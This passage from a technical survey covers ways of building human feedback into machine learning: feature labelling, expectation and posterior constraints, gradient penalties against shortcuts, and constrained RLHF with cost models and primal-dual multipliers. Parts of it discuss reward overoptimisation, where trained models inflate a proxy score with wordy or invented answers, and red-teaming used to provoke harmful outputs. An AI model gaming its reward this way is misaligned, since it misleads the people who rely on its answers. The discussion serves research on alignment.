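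A user's word therefore changes how much the existing labelled examples count for one prediction, rather than restricting a parameter or creating a pseudo-label. A bad word can still distort that prediction, but it doesn't add a batch of wrongly labelled messages to the training data. The drawback is that the program must retrain for every message, though this takes milliseconds with small training sets.

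Wong and colleagues tested their method with 43 people who had no background in machine learning. Each had 12 minutes to read 24 labelled newsgroup messages on four topics and highlight anything that seemed typical of a topic. Participants highlighted about 32 words, phrases or other features each, and 40% of these were new to the model. The method was significantly more accurate than support vector machines that also used the highlighted features, both with all of these features and with only those the model already had.

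They also simulated an ideal user, a program that used all the correct labels to choose the ten most informative words for each topic. On the newsgroup messages, these words raised the average F1 of locally weighted regression across topics from 0.652 to 0.777, compared with 0.749 for the best support vector machine. Words chosen by real people helped less. The most informative word for Medicine was "writes", which no participant chose because it has no obvious connection with medicine. Its usefulness may well be a quirk of that collection, so leaving it out could work better on new mail, even though it looks like a mistake on the test set.

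### Constraints and pseudo-labels on six datasets

Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, extended the comparison to six collections of text and to methods that use unlabelled data. They included a method that works like a soft constraint and two that use chosen words to label unlabelled texts, so their study examines the two general ideas more closely than the 2009 experiment could. They did not test the 2009 constraints or user co-training.

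The constraint method, generalized expectation, penalises a model when its average prediction for texts containing a word departs from a target, such as 90% for the class the user chose for that word. One pseudo-label method trains a support vector machine on texts labelled from the chosen words. The other does the same with naive Bayes and then re-estimates the labels. The table shows F1 scores with six labelled texts and ten words from the simulated user per class. The means are calculated from the published scores.

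| Dataset | No chosen words | Constraint-type | Pseudo-labels, support vector machine | Pseudo-labels, naive Bayes | Locally weighted, with unlabelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.652 | 0.823 | 0.809 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Modapte | 0.774 | 0.766 | 0.827 | 0.431 | 0.844 |
| RCV1 | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.649 | 0.535 | 0.643 |
| Industry Sectors | 0.396 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.460 | 0.703 |
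| WebKb | 0.670 | 0.876 | 0.851 | 0.601 | 0.745 |
| Movie Review | 0.628 | 0.782 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.708 |
| Mean | 0.612 | 0.744 | 0.759 | 0.596 | 0.757 |

The first column of scores is for locally weighted regression trained on the labelled texts alone. The constraint-type method beat the support vector machine with pseudo-labels on four datasets and lost on two, and their mean scores are close. The two pseudo-label methods differ far more. With ideal words, the choice between constraining a model and labelling data for it therefore mattered less than the choice of main model and the details of the algorithm. The 2009 experiment could not have shown this because it had only one main model and one version of each idea.

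Das and colleagues also measured the effects of chosen words and unlabelled texts separately. Chosen words alone improved locally weighted regression on all six datasets. Unlabelled texts alone made it worse on four, and also made naive Bayes worse on four. Adding unlabelled texts to chosen words helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The researchers concluded that asking people for words is more reliable than using unlabelled texts. This is a reason to be wary of user co-training, which can use a person's words only through unlabelled messages.

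The researchers' own method was not always the most accurate. When they used real people's words and no unlabelled texts, the most accurate algorithm overall was a form of naive Bayes with a larger imaginary count for each word that a person had chosen. This is close to letting the user adjust the model's parameters directly, and is much simpler than either of the 2009 methods. When unlabelled texts were available, locally weighted regression did best on people's words. Both results come from the newsgroup messages, the only dataset used in the user study.

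### Why the comparison remains incomplete

In 2021, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study comparing ways of updating a model across tasks and architectures. The work by Das and colleagues, which is not among the 15 studies they surveyed, fills a small part of that gap. It covers several kinds of text and several algorithms, but all the tasks are classification, all the models are older than today's neural language models, and most of the feedback is simulated.

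Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute the gap partly to how researchers run their experiments. Results from user studies depend on the interface, the wording of the instructions, the participants and their incentives, so studies are hard to compare. Most papers report only a model's performance before and after the feedback, or compare different settings of their own method. None of the studies they surveyed considered the combined efficiency of producing explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model. They propose a standard benchmark so that researchers can test different methods under the same conditions.

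## Constraints on a model's predictions and explanations

The 2009 constraints restrict a model's parameters, so they work only if the model has a parameter for what the user means, whereas a constraint on predictions doesn't need one. When a user says that "puck" is a sign of hockey, a developer can translate the remark into "messages containing 'puck' are about hockey 90% of the time". A program checks whether a classifier satisfies this constraint by averaging its probabilities for hockey over the unlabelled messages that contain the word. This check requires no labels and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities, even one that doesn't use words as features.

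Some requests that the 2009 method could not express become simple. One is the request to file a reply with the message it answers. As a condition on predictions, it is:

P(Personal | reply) = P(Personal | original message)

with a similar condition for each of the other folders.

Percentages also allow for exceptions, which a margin does not, and an unsure user can give a range. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (Bellare, Druck and McCallum, 2009) gives the example that 70% to 90% of documents containing "firewire" are about Macs. A model whose average prediction for these documents is already in that range needs no correction.

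### Three ways to write the objective

Generalized expectation criteria add the requirement to the training objective as a cost:

make L(θ) + c · D(target, average prediction) as small as possible

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the target for "puck" is 90% hockey and the model's average is 72%, then:

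D = 0.9 log(0.9/0.72) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.28) = 0.098

This is a soft constraint with a price on both sides of the target, so it also discourages the model from overshooting.

Druck, Mann and McCallum used this objective without any labelled documents in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria* (2008). They replaced L(θ) with only a penalty on the square of each weight, which determines how the model reaches the target. A weight of 2 on "puck" alone gives a penalty of 4, while weights of 1 on both "puck" and "goal" give a penalty of 2. If the two words usually occur together, both solutions give similar predictions, and training leads to the one with the smaller penalty. The model therefore learns about "goal" from a remark about "puck", as it could with user co-training.

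Constraint-driven learning, which Chang, Ratinov and Roth introduced in 2007, applies the constraints when it labels the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled example x, it looks for the labels y that maximise:

log p(y | x; θ) − c × (amount by which y violates the constraints)

The method then retrains the model on those labels and repeats the process. It suits tasks where one example needs many labels, such as marking which words of a citation are the author, title and date. A constraint might be that each field appears only once. Perdikis, Leeb and colleagues (2015), in *Context-aware learning for finite mixture models*, object that the method needs labelled examples to start from, discards the model's uncertainty and has many settings to tune.

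Posterior regularization keeps that uncertainty. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, introduce a second set of probabilities, q, for the labels of the unlabelled messages. With p for the model's own probabilities, the problem is:

make L(θ) + KL(q ‖ p) as small as possible over θ and q, where q must meet the constraints

KL is the same divergence as above. The constraint is hard for q but not for the model, because training only moves the model towards q. If no q can meet all the constraints, the developer can add slack variables with a penalty, as for any other soft constraint.

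| Method | What the constraint acts on | Labels for unlabelled messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized expectation | The model's average prediction | None |
| Constraint-driven learning | The choice of labels | Whole labels, chosen again in each round |
| Posterior regularization | The probabilities q | Fractional labels, recalculated in each round |

### The two steps of posterior regularization

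Training alternates between finding q and refitting the model, as in expectation-maximisation. The one difference is that ordinary expectation-maximisation estimates the missing labels using the model's own probabilities, whereas posterior regularization first moves these to the nearest probabilities that meet the constraints.

Suppose ten unlabelled messages contain "puck", and q must give them an average probability of at least 90% for hockey. The solution multiplies the odds of hockey in each message by the same factor:

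q(hockey) / q(not hockey) = e^λ × p(hockey) / p(not hockey)

Here λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. In the invented example below, λ is 1.48, which multiplies the odds by 4.4.

| Messages containing "puck" | p(hockey) | q(hockey) |
|---|---|---|
| Five match reports | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Four notes about tickets | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| One about a puck-shaped computer mouse | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.90 |

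In the other step, the program refits the model with q as fractional labels. The four notes about tickets previously counted as 2.4 hockey messages and now count as 3.5, so the word "tickets" becomes a stronger sign of hockey. The refitted model gives new probabilities, and the program adjusts them again. Ganchev and colleagues prove that no round makes the objective worse, although training can stop at a local optimum.

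The constraint acts only during training, so the final model is still ordinary naive Bayes. It stays fast but may not meet the requirement exactly on new mail. A program can also apply the constraint when it makes predictions, by using q instead of p. Ganchev and colleagues found that this improved results in two of their four applications, which included matching words between translated sentences.

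Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a reward, uses almost the same formula. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, show that some of its algorithms choose new behaviour q that earns more reward while staying close to the old behaviour p:

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(α × reward(x))

The reward replaces the constraint, but the developer chooses α in advance, while λ takes whatever value brings the average to 90%. Hu and colleagues used this correspondence to learn the uncertain parts of a constraint from data, so that a developer doesn't have to specify all of it.

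### What the experiments found

Druck and colleagues compared generalized expectation with a method much like the user feedback classifier. That method labelled each unlabelled document by a vote among chosen words, then trained an ordinary model on the results. A simulated expert with access to the correct labels supplied the words. Generalized expectation had the higher F1 on eight of nine text collections. Its average F1, calculated from the published scores, was 0.78, against 0.69 for the model trained on the votes. The votes alone averaged 0.72, slightly better than the model trained on them.

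The researchers' explanation is that labelling a document implies something about every word in it. If a document is labelled "hockey" because it contains "puck", the model also learns to treat "Tuesday" and "regards" as signs of hockey. Generalized expectation constrains only the words that the user commented on, and the penalty on weights determines the rest. This result favours constraints more than the later comparison by Das and colleagues, in which generalized expectation and the better pseudo-label method had similar average scores. The advantage of generalized expectation evidently depends on which pseudo-label method it is compared with.

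Druck and colleagues also timed three people as they labelled 100 words and 100 documents for each of three sorting tasks. On average, labelling words was 3.7 times faster and gave final accuracy one percentage point higher. On one task, separating posts about IBM computers from posts about Macs, a minute of labelling words gave 80% accuracy, while ten minutes of labelling documents gave 77%. But the classifiers trained on documents used a different semi-supervised method, whose accuracy fluctuated from one half-minute to the next, so some of the difference may be due to that method rather than to the kind of feedback.

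Bellare and colleagues compared all three formulations, using their own version of posterior regularization. They derived the same objective differently and added soft targets such as the 90% for "puck". They tested their method against generalized expectation on ten combinations of text collection and word list. It was significantly better on three and significantly worse on two, and the average F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.676 and 0.672.

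The difference in computation is larger for sequences, where a model labels every word. Generalized expectation has to calculate how each constraint varies together with each of the model's features, which multiplies the work by the number of possible labels. On apartment advertisements with 11 labels, generalized expectation reached 66.6% accuracy, against 61.2% for the method of Bellare and colleagues. The latter method was fast enough to add a constraint that 90% of words have the same label as the word before, which raised its accuracy to 68.1%. Adding this constraint to generalized expectation would have multiplied the running time by another 11.

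Constraint-driven learning was tested on labelling the words in citations, with 1,000 unlabelled citations available. The constraints included "quotations can appear only in titles" and "four digits starting with 19 or 20 are a date". The table gives the share of words labelled correctly.

| Labelled citations | Labels only | Posterior regularization | Constraint-driven learning |
|---|---|---|---|
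| 5 | 62.2% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| 20 | 79.8% | 85.1% | 79.4% |
| 300 | 94.0% | 94.8% | 88.2% |

Bellare and colleagues present this as an improvement of 3 to 6 percentage points over constraint-driven learning. But with 20 or 300 labelled citations, their model was already more accurate than constraint-driven learning before they applied any constraints. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the underlying model, and we can't tell from the table how much fractional labels contributed. Comparing the two middle columns shows the effect of the constraints more clearly. They added 12 points with five labelled citations, 5 points with 20, and less than one with 300.

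### Agreement as a constraint

Constraint-driven learning and posterior regularization both train the model on pseudo-labels, which are labels that no person assigned. The constraint determines these labels.

The connection also works in the other direction, because the agreement that co-training relies on can be written as a constraint. Ganchev and some of the same colleagues did this in 2008 for two classifiers with different views. Let p₁ and p₂ be their probabilities for a message, and let q cover both of their answers. The constraint is that, for every folder y:

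q(first classifier answers y) = q(second classifier answers y)

The nearest q that meets this condition has an exact formula. It gives both classifiers the same probabilities, and its distance from their original predictions becomes a penalty on disagreement:

shared probability of y ∝ √(p₁(y) p₂(y))

penalty = −2 log Σ √(p₁(y) p₂(y)), summing over folders

The penalty is proportional to the Bhattacharyya distance, a standard measure of how little two distributions overlap. Examples with two folders show how it behaves.

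| First classifier's P(Personal) | Second classifier's P(Personal) | Shared probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

In the middle row, the more confident classifier has more influence but doesn't determine the result alone. Co-training might instead add the message to the training set as Personal and never revise that label. In the last row, two equally confident classifiers disagree, and the shared probability of 0.50 favours neither folder.

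A developer could apply the same constraint to the user feedback classifier and the main model if the feedback classifier produced probabilities. The message in the earlier example contains "dinner", a word the user chose for Personal, but naive Bayes gives the message a 99% probability of belonging in Enron News. The 2008 rule would label it Personal, and the 2009 rule would almost certainly leave it out. If the feedback classifier gave Personal a probability of 0.9, the shared probability of Personal would be 0.23. The message would then count as about a quarter of a Personal message, so the user's opinion would have some effect without overruling the model.

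The constraint doesn't remove co-training's central weakness, since two classifiers that agree on a wrong answer incur no penalty.

In 2009, Stumpf and colleagues compared two methods that differ in several design choices: whether the feedback acts on parameters or predictions, whether contrary evidence can override it, whether pseudo-labels are whole or fractional, and whether the program revises them. Posterior regularization combines a constraint on predictions with fractional labels that it recalculates in every round, so a developer doesn't have to choose between the two 2009 methods.

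### Constraints on explanations

People sometimes object to a model's reason even when its answer is correct. For example, a program may correctly file Mom's message under Personal, but do so because it contains "regards". A constraint on the prediction would not help, because the prediction is already right. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a method called Right for the Right Reasons, in which the user marks the features that should not matter in an example and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them.

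The method measures sensitivity by the input gradient, which is the rate at which the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly. With M = 1 for marked features and M = 0 for the rest, the objective is:

make L(θ) + c · Σ (M × input gradient)² as small as possible

The sum covers every feature of every training example. In a linear model, the gradient for a word is the word's weight, which is the same in every message. Marking "weekend" in one message therefore reduces its weight everywhere, much like deleting the word in the 2009 algorithm. A neural network's gradient can differ between messages. The network could therefore learn to ignore "weekend" in a shutdown notice and still use it in a message about a family visit, which is closer to the user's feedback about a single message.

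Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared this method with five others in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They used two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, and added a square to the training images that revealed the correct class. The square is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the class in training but is otherwise unrelated to it. The test images had no such clue. The researchers marked the square as irrelevant and measured accuracy on the test images.

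| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Images without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Images with squares, no feedback | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Added counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% |
| Reward for using relevant regions | 96.6% | 58.2% |

The gradient penalty repaired all the damage in both cases. The counterexample method instead uses the same marks to add images in which the marked region no longer reveals the answer. The two methods again gave similar results, but counterexamples needed considerably more feedback than the gradient penalty, which needed only a few dozen marked images.

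Rewarding the model for using relevant regions gave no better accuracy on clothing images than training with no feedback. The reward does not penalise the use of irrelevant regions, so a model can use both the sleeve of a shirt and the square.

Users normally correct a model that is already trained, so Friedrich and colleagues also started applying the methods after 50 passes through the training data, when the model relied on the square. The gradient penalty again restored accuracy after a sharp temporary drop. Accuracy did not recover with two of the other methods.

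### Why most explanation constraints are penalties

*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 methods that let people correct a model through explanations. Ten add a term to the loss and six change the data, but only one imposes a hard constraint.

Methods probably use penalties rather than strict constraints largely because penalties are more convenient. A penalty adds one term for the usual training procedure to minimise, while enforcing the same requirement strictly on 1,000 images with 16 marked pixels each would take 16,000 constraints, each with its own multiplier. Exact compliance also matters less because an explanation only approximately measures what the model uses.

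The price of convenience is that the developer doesn't control how far the model complies. Suppose the data alone favour a weight of 1 for a marked word, and moving away from that value costs (w − 1)². With a penalty of c·w², the best weight is:

w = 1 / (1 + c)

The weight is 0.5 at c = 1 and 0.1 at c = 9, and it never reaches zero. A large enough linear penalty on slack can enforce full compliance, but a squared penalty becomes too weak near zero to do so. Ross and colleagues advise choosing c so that the two parts of the loss have a similar size. This keeps either part from dominating, but the developer still can't tell how much the model will depend on the forbidden feature. Ramirez and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties therefore applies here too, at least when a person wants to eliminate the model's dependence on a feature rather than reduce it.

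### How a model can comply and still be wrong

An average can be right while individual predictions are wrong. In the "puck" example, the correct answer is nine hockey messages and one message about a computer mouse, which meets the 90% target exactly. Posterior regularization also meets the target exactly, but it does so by raising the probability of hockey for all ten messages. For the message about the mouse, that probability rises from 30% to 65%, so the model classified it correctly before the feedback and learns the wrong answer afterwards. If the user files that message correctly, its label becomes fixed, but the average doesn't show the user that the message is misclassified.

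Explanation constraints have a similar gap between the test and its purpose, because a small gradient doesn't prove that a feature is unused. Suppose x is 1 if a message contains a marked word and 0 if it doesn't, and a unit inside a neural network computes:

h = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

At both values of x, the slope of h is about 0.0009, so the penalty on anything the network derives from h is close to zero. But h is almost 0 without the word and almost 1 with it, so the rest of the network can still rely completely on h. The penalty misses this because the gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to x, while a real message either contains the word or doesn't. Deleting the word and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the network relies on it.

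Friedrich and colleagues found that the methods tend to correct the particular kind of explanation they train on. They measured how strongly each kind of explanation highlighted the square in the digit images. After training with the gradient penalty, the score fell from 23% to 0% for input gradients, from 39% to 13% for GradCAM, which uses the network's internal image features, and from 60% to 32% for LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction.

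These figures may reflect LIME's unreliability rather than continued use of the square, since the model's accuracy had fully recovered. GradCAM was unreliable in one of the researchers' examples, where it didn't highlight the square even though the uncorrected model depended on it. A user who saw only that explanation would have had no reason to object. Accuracy on images without the shortcut is a better test than any of the explanations, but it requires knowing what the shortcut is and having images that lack it.

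Suppressing one shortcut can also make the model rely on another. Suppose "server" and "shutdown" always occur together, and each has a weight of −1 for Personal. If the user marks "server" as irrelevant, its weight can fall to zero while the weight of "shutdown" goes to −2. The explanation changes as requested, but every prediction stays the same. The link between related words helps generalized expectation spread a remark about "puck" to "goal", but here it undoes the correction.

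Friedrich and colleagues encountered this problem in photographs of skin lesions, some of which contain coloured patches unrelated to the diagnosis. Penalising the patches reduced their score under input gradients from 33% to 17%, but accuracy did not improve. The new explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, another possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about. They regard this discovery as a benefit of the method, because a person can then mark the corners too. They also suggest marking relevant regions as well as irrelevant ones, since a penalty alone does not indicate which regions the model should use.

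## Constraints in training language models on human preferences

People who object to a chatbot's answer seldom know which word or parameter to blame, so a constraint has to apply to the answer as a whole. The usual way to train on their judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe in its standard form. Developers first train a language model on example answers. People then compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. It assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

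P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. Training also penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, because a model trained only to raise its score starts to write worse answers.

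A single score has to combine qualities that can conflict. A full reply to a question about how to commit a crime is more helpful than a refusal, and more harmful. The constrained version scores the two separately:

make expected reward as large as possible, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The cost is a score from a third network, the cost model, which is trained on people's separate judgements of harm. The expected cost is the average cost of the language model's answers, and the developer sets the limit, d.

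### The primal-dual loop

Training repeats three steps:

1. Update the language model to increase reward − λ × cost.
2. Generate answers and measure their average cost.
3. Raise the multiplier λ if the average is above d, and lower it if the average is below d.

The procedure is called primal-dual because it updates both the model's parameters (the primal variables) and the multiplier (the dual variable).

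In the following invented example, d is zero. For any multiplier λ, the language model settles at an average cost of 2 − 2λ and a reward of 5 − λ². Step 3 adds 0.9 times the average cost to the multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Average cost | Reward | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 5.0 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.80 | −1.60 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 4.9 | 1.51 |

The right multiplier is 1, which gives a cost of zero and a reward of 4. The loop overshoots it in the second round and produces a model that is far more cautious than the limit requires. The multiplier then falls too far, and the third model is over the limit again. Each swing is a fifth smaller than the last, so the loop eventually settles.

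If step 3 added the full average cost, the cost would alternate between 2 and −2 for ever. Its average over the rounds would be zero, as required, but no single model's cost would be close to zero. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for averages over training, while a developer releases one model. *ReLOAD* (2023) and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) address this problem with "optimistic" updates, which use the latest change to predict the next one, so that the final model also converges.

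A step of 0.5 would reach the right multiplier in one move here, but a developer doesn't know in advance how cost will respond. In real training, the developer also measures cost on small, noisy batches, and the multiplier keeps climbing during the many updates the language model needs to react to it. Ramirez and colleagues recommend damping, in which the multiplier also responds to changes in the violation. The multiplier can then start to fall while cost is still above the limit but dropping, though damping adds more settings to tune.

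### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) believed *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. It used an annotation scheme from *BeaverTails* (2023). Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and privacy violations, and marked it as safe or harmful. They then ranked answers to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

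The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and from the safe and harmful labels. Rankings alone determine only differences between scores, so the labels were needed to make zero the boundary between answers the model classifies as safe (negative cost) and harmful (positive cost). This stage discarded the annotators' reasons, though. When an annotator flagged a privacy violation, the cost model learned only that the answer was harmful.

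Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model that gave both safe and harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds. Each round used new preference data and new reward and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, they also red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to provoke harmful answers, and added the successful prompts to the training set. The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

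On the researchers' own evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B, respectively.

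The fall in harmful answers reflects three rounds of new data as well as the constraint. A comparison with fixed weights shows more clearly what the constraint contributed. Dai and colleagues trained models on reward − ν × cost with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than the adjusted multiplier did. GPT-4 judged the results. The researchers tried no values between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

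Later systems kept the objective but applied it differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier updates for models that also take images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper's method needs two trained models, whereas Safe RLHF needs three. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

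### Constraints that stop the reward from rising

A reward model only approximates what people want. As training pushes its score up, the answers improve at first and then get worse, for example by becoming wordy or including invented facts to sound expert. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to stop training from pushing a score past the point where it stops being a reliable guide.

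The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two automatic scores as rewards. One measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used an average of other automatic measures of text quality. For each reward, they called the score at which this average stopped rising the "proxy point". Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of proxy points differed from the points they found by training on each reward alone.

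The most successful version kept GPT-2 as close as possible to its original state while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. It ended with a better evaluation score than training with fixed weights, although the researchers allowed ten runs to tune the weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. It was also more stable when trained three times as long. Proxy points 10% too low or too high gave worse results.

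The constraints were hard to work with. A version that maximised the rewards while keeping them below the proxy points did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. They also had to keep the multipliers within fixed bounds. The method also needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the proxy points.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained a reward model based on Llama3-8B and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained three smaller reward models, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, on its judgements and used them to train Alpaca-7B. The constraint kept the smaller model's score near the proxy point, as intended, but the true score kept changing. Two language models can get the same score with very different answers, so limiting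 the score can't guarantee that the answers are good.

The researchers traced much of the problem to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. When an answer contained only words that the training data made plausible in their context, the smaller model agreed with the larger one on 75.9% of comparisons. For other answers, the figure was 58.1%, not far above chance. Their replacement gives the lowest possible value to any word that the training data don't support and leaves other values unchanged. With all three reward models, it reached a higher "true" score than five alternatives, including the constrained method, a penalty on divergence and combinations of several reward models. But the "true" score came from another network, which judges more consistently than people do.

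### Constraints or fixed penalties

A developer could avoid the primal-dual loop by choosing λ once and keeping it. Ramirez and colleagues mainly object that the right coefficient for such a fixed penalty is hard to find and may not exist, and both objections apply to language models too. They tested how hard tuning is on a small classification task, in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 reached 70%. The constrained model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked. The loop added about 5% to the running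 time of this task.

They also argue that stated limits improve accountability, because others can check and dispute them, and relaxing one is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient can relax a requirement just as much but look like routine tuning. A developer who wants no unsafe answers may end up with a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, without ever stating that trade.

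*ReLOAD* gives a mathematical reason why even the right multiplier may fail as a fixed weight. Suppose that for one prompt a model can refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, or answer, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 1. If the average cost cannot exceed zero, the model earns the most reward by answering half the time. But it will always answer if the fixed weight on cost is below 2, and always refuse if the weight is above 2. At exactly 2, both options score the same, so the objective does not favour an even split over any other.

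This objection has less force in RLHF, because of the penalty for departing from the original model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* gives a formula for the best model at a fixed weight. If the original model refuses half the time and β is the coefficient of the divergence penalty, the formula gives:

odds of answering = e^((4 − 2λ)/β)

With β = 1, the model answers 73% of the time at λ = 1.5, 50% at λ = 2 and 27% at λ = 2.5. A fixed weight of 2 now gives the right solution, and a weight that is off by 0.5 changes the answer rate by only 23 percentage points. With β = 0.1, the model answers over 99.99% of the time at λ = 1.5 and under 0.01% at λ = 2.5. How well a fixed weight works therefore depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

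Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences, and concede that penalties also suit quantities with no clear threshold, fit ordinary training software and often work well enough. But the best case for penalties rests on a kind their criticism doesn't cover, the soft constraint's penalty on slack, which applies only above the limit. In the example with three rounds, a penalty of 3 for each unit of average cost above zero would lead to an average cost of exactly zero, as would any other penalty above 1 per unit. Because the penalty per unit is fixed, there is no multiplier to oscillate. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also replaces Safe RLHF's adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty. The drawback of penalising only violations is that noisy measurements near the limit switch the penalty on and off, and the developer still has to check that the penalty is high enough.

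The dispute may matter less for a language model than it first appears. The accountability argument requires a limit that an outsider can interpret, but the meaning of "average cost at most −3" depends on a cost model that the developer trained. If the developer replaces that model, the requirement changes even though d stays the same.

### Whether the cost model and the limit mean what people meant

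A constraint works only as well as the cost model that measures compliance. In Safe RLHF, the first round's cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test answers as safe or harmful. Accuracy was about 85% in the next two rounds, when the data included red-teaming prompts. The cost models agreed with people's rankings of harm about 75% of the time. Some of that disagreement must come from the annotators, who agreed with one another on only two-thirds of safety judgements.

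These errors matter more as the language model improves. Suppose that 2.45% of 1,000 answers are harmful, as in the final evaluation, and that the cost model misclassifies 14% of both harmful and harmless answers. It would flag about 158 answers, only 21 of them harmful. Training to reduce cost would then mostly penalise acceptable answers. Training can also lead the language model towards harmful answers that the cost model misses. Dai, Chen and colleagues found that reward models judge unfamiliar answers poorly, and a cost model trained on similar comparisons probably has the same weakness.

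The limit on average cost needs its own justification because the average doesn't determine how many answers are harmful. The labels used in Safe RLHF tie each answer's cost to a probability of harm, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3. If half the answers had a cost of −10 and the other half a cost of +4, the average would be −3, but about half the answers would be harmful. Dai and colleagues describe d, which sets the limit, as a control on the probability of harmful answers, but this is true only if the costs keep roughly the same spread.

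Chittepu and colleagues dropped the labels and trained the cost model only on rankings. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the fit to those rankings unchanged, so the human data no longer determine what a limit of zero means. A developer could tie the limit to human judgments again by having people label a sample of answers and choosing the limit that gives an acceptable share of harmful ones.

Constrained training also assumes that a model that meets the limit in training will meet it in use. Ramirez and colleagues accept that it may not, and note that penalties have the same problem. Safe RLHF trained and tested its models on single questions and answers, so its results don't cover long conversations, in which a user can approach a harmful request gradually. Even after a round of constrained training, red-teamers could find prompts on which the model failed.

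In the three-round example, the first and third models exceeded the limit during training. That is harmless in a laboratory, but not if people are using the model while it learns from them. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every model that runs during training to meet all the constraints, including versions created only to try out a change.

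### Average limits and rare, severe answers

Dai and colleagues first required every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. This limit is a hard constraint in form, but individual answers can still have a cost above zero.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 990 are harmless and have a cost of −4 each, and ten are severely harmful and have a cost of +20 each. The table shows how several possible requirements apply to these answers.

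| Requirement | Value | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most −3 | −3.76 | Yes |
| Average cost at most −3, with 95% confidence | −3.64 | Yes |
| Average of the worst 10% at most 0 | −1.6 | Yes |
| Average of the worst 5% at most 0 | +0.8 | No |
| Every answer at most 0 | +20 at worst | No |

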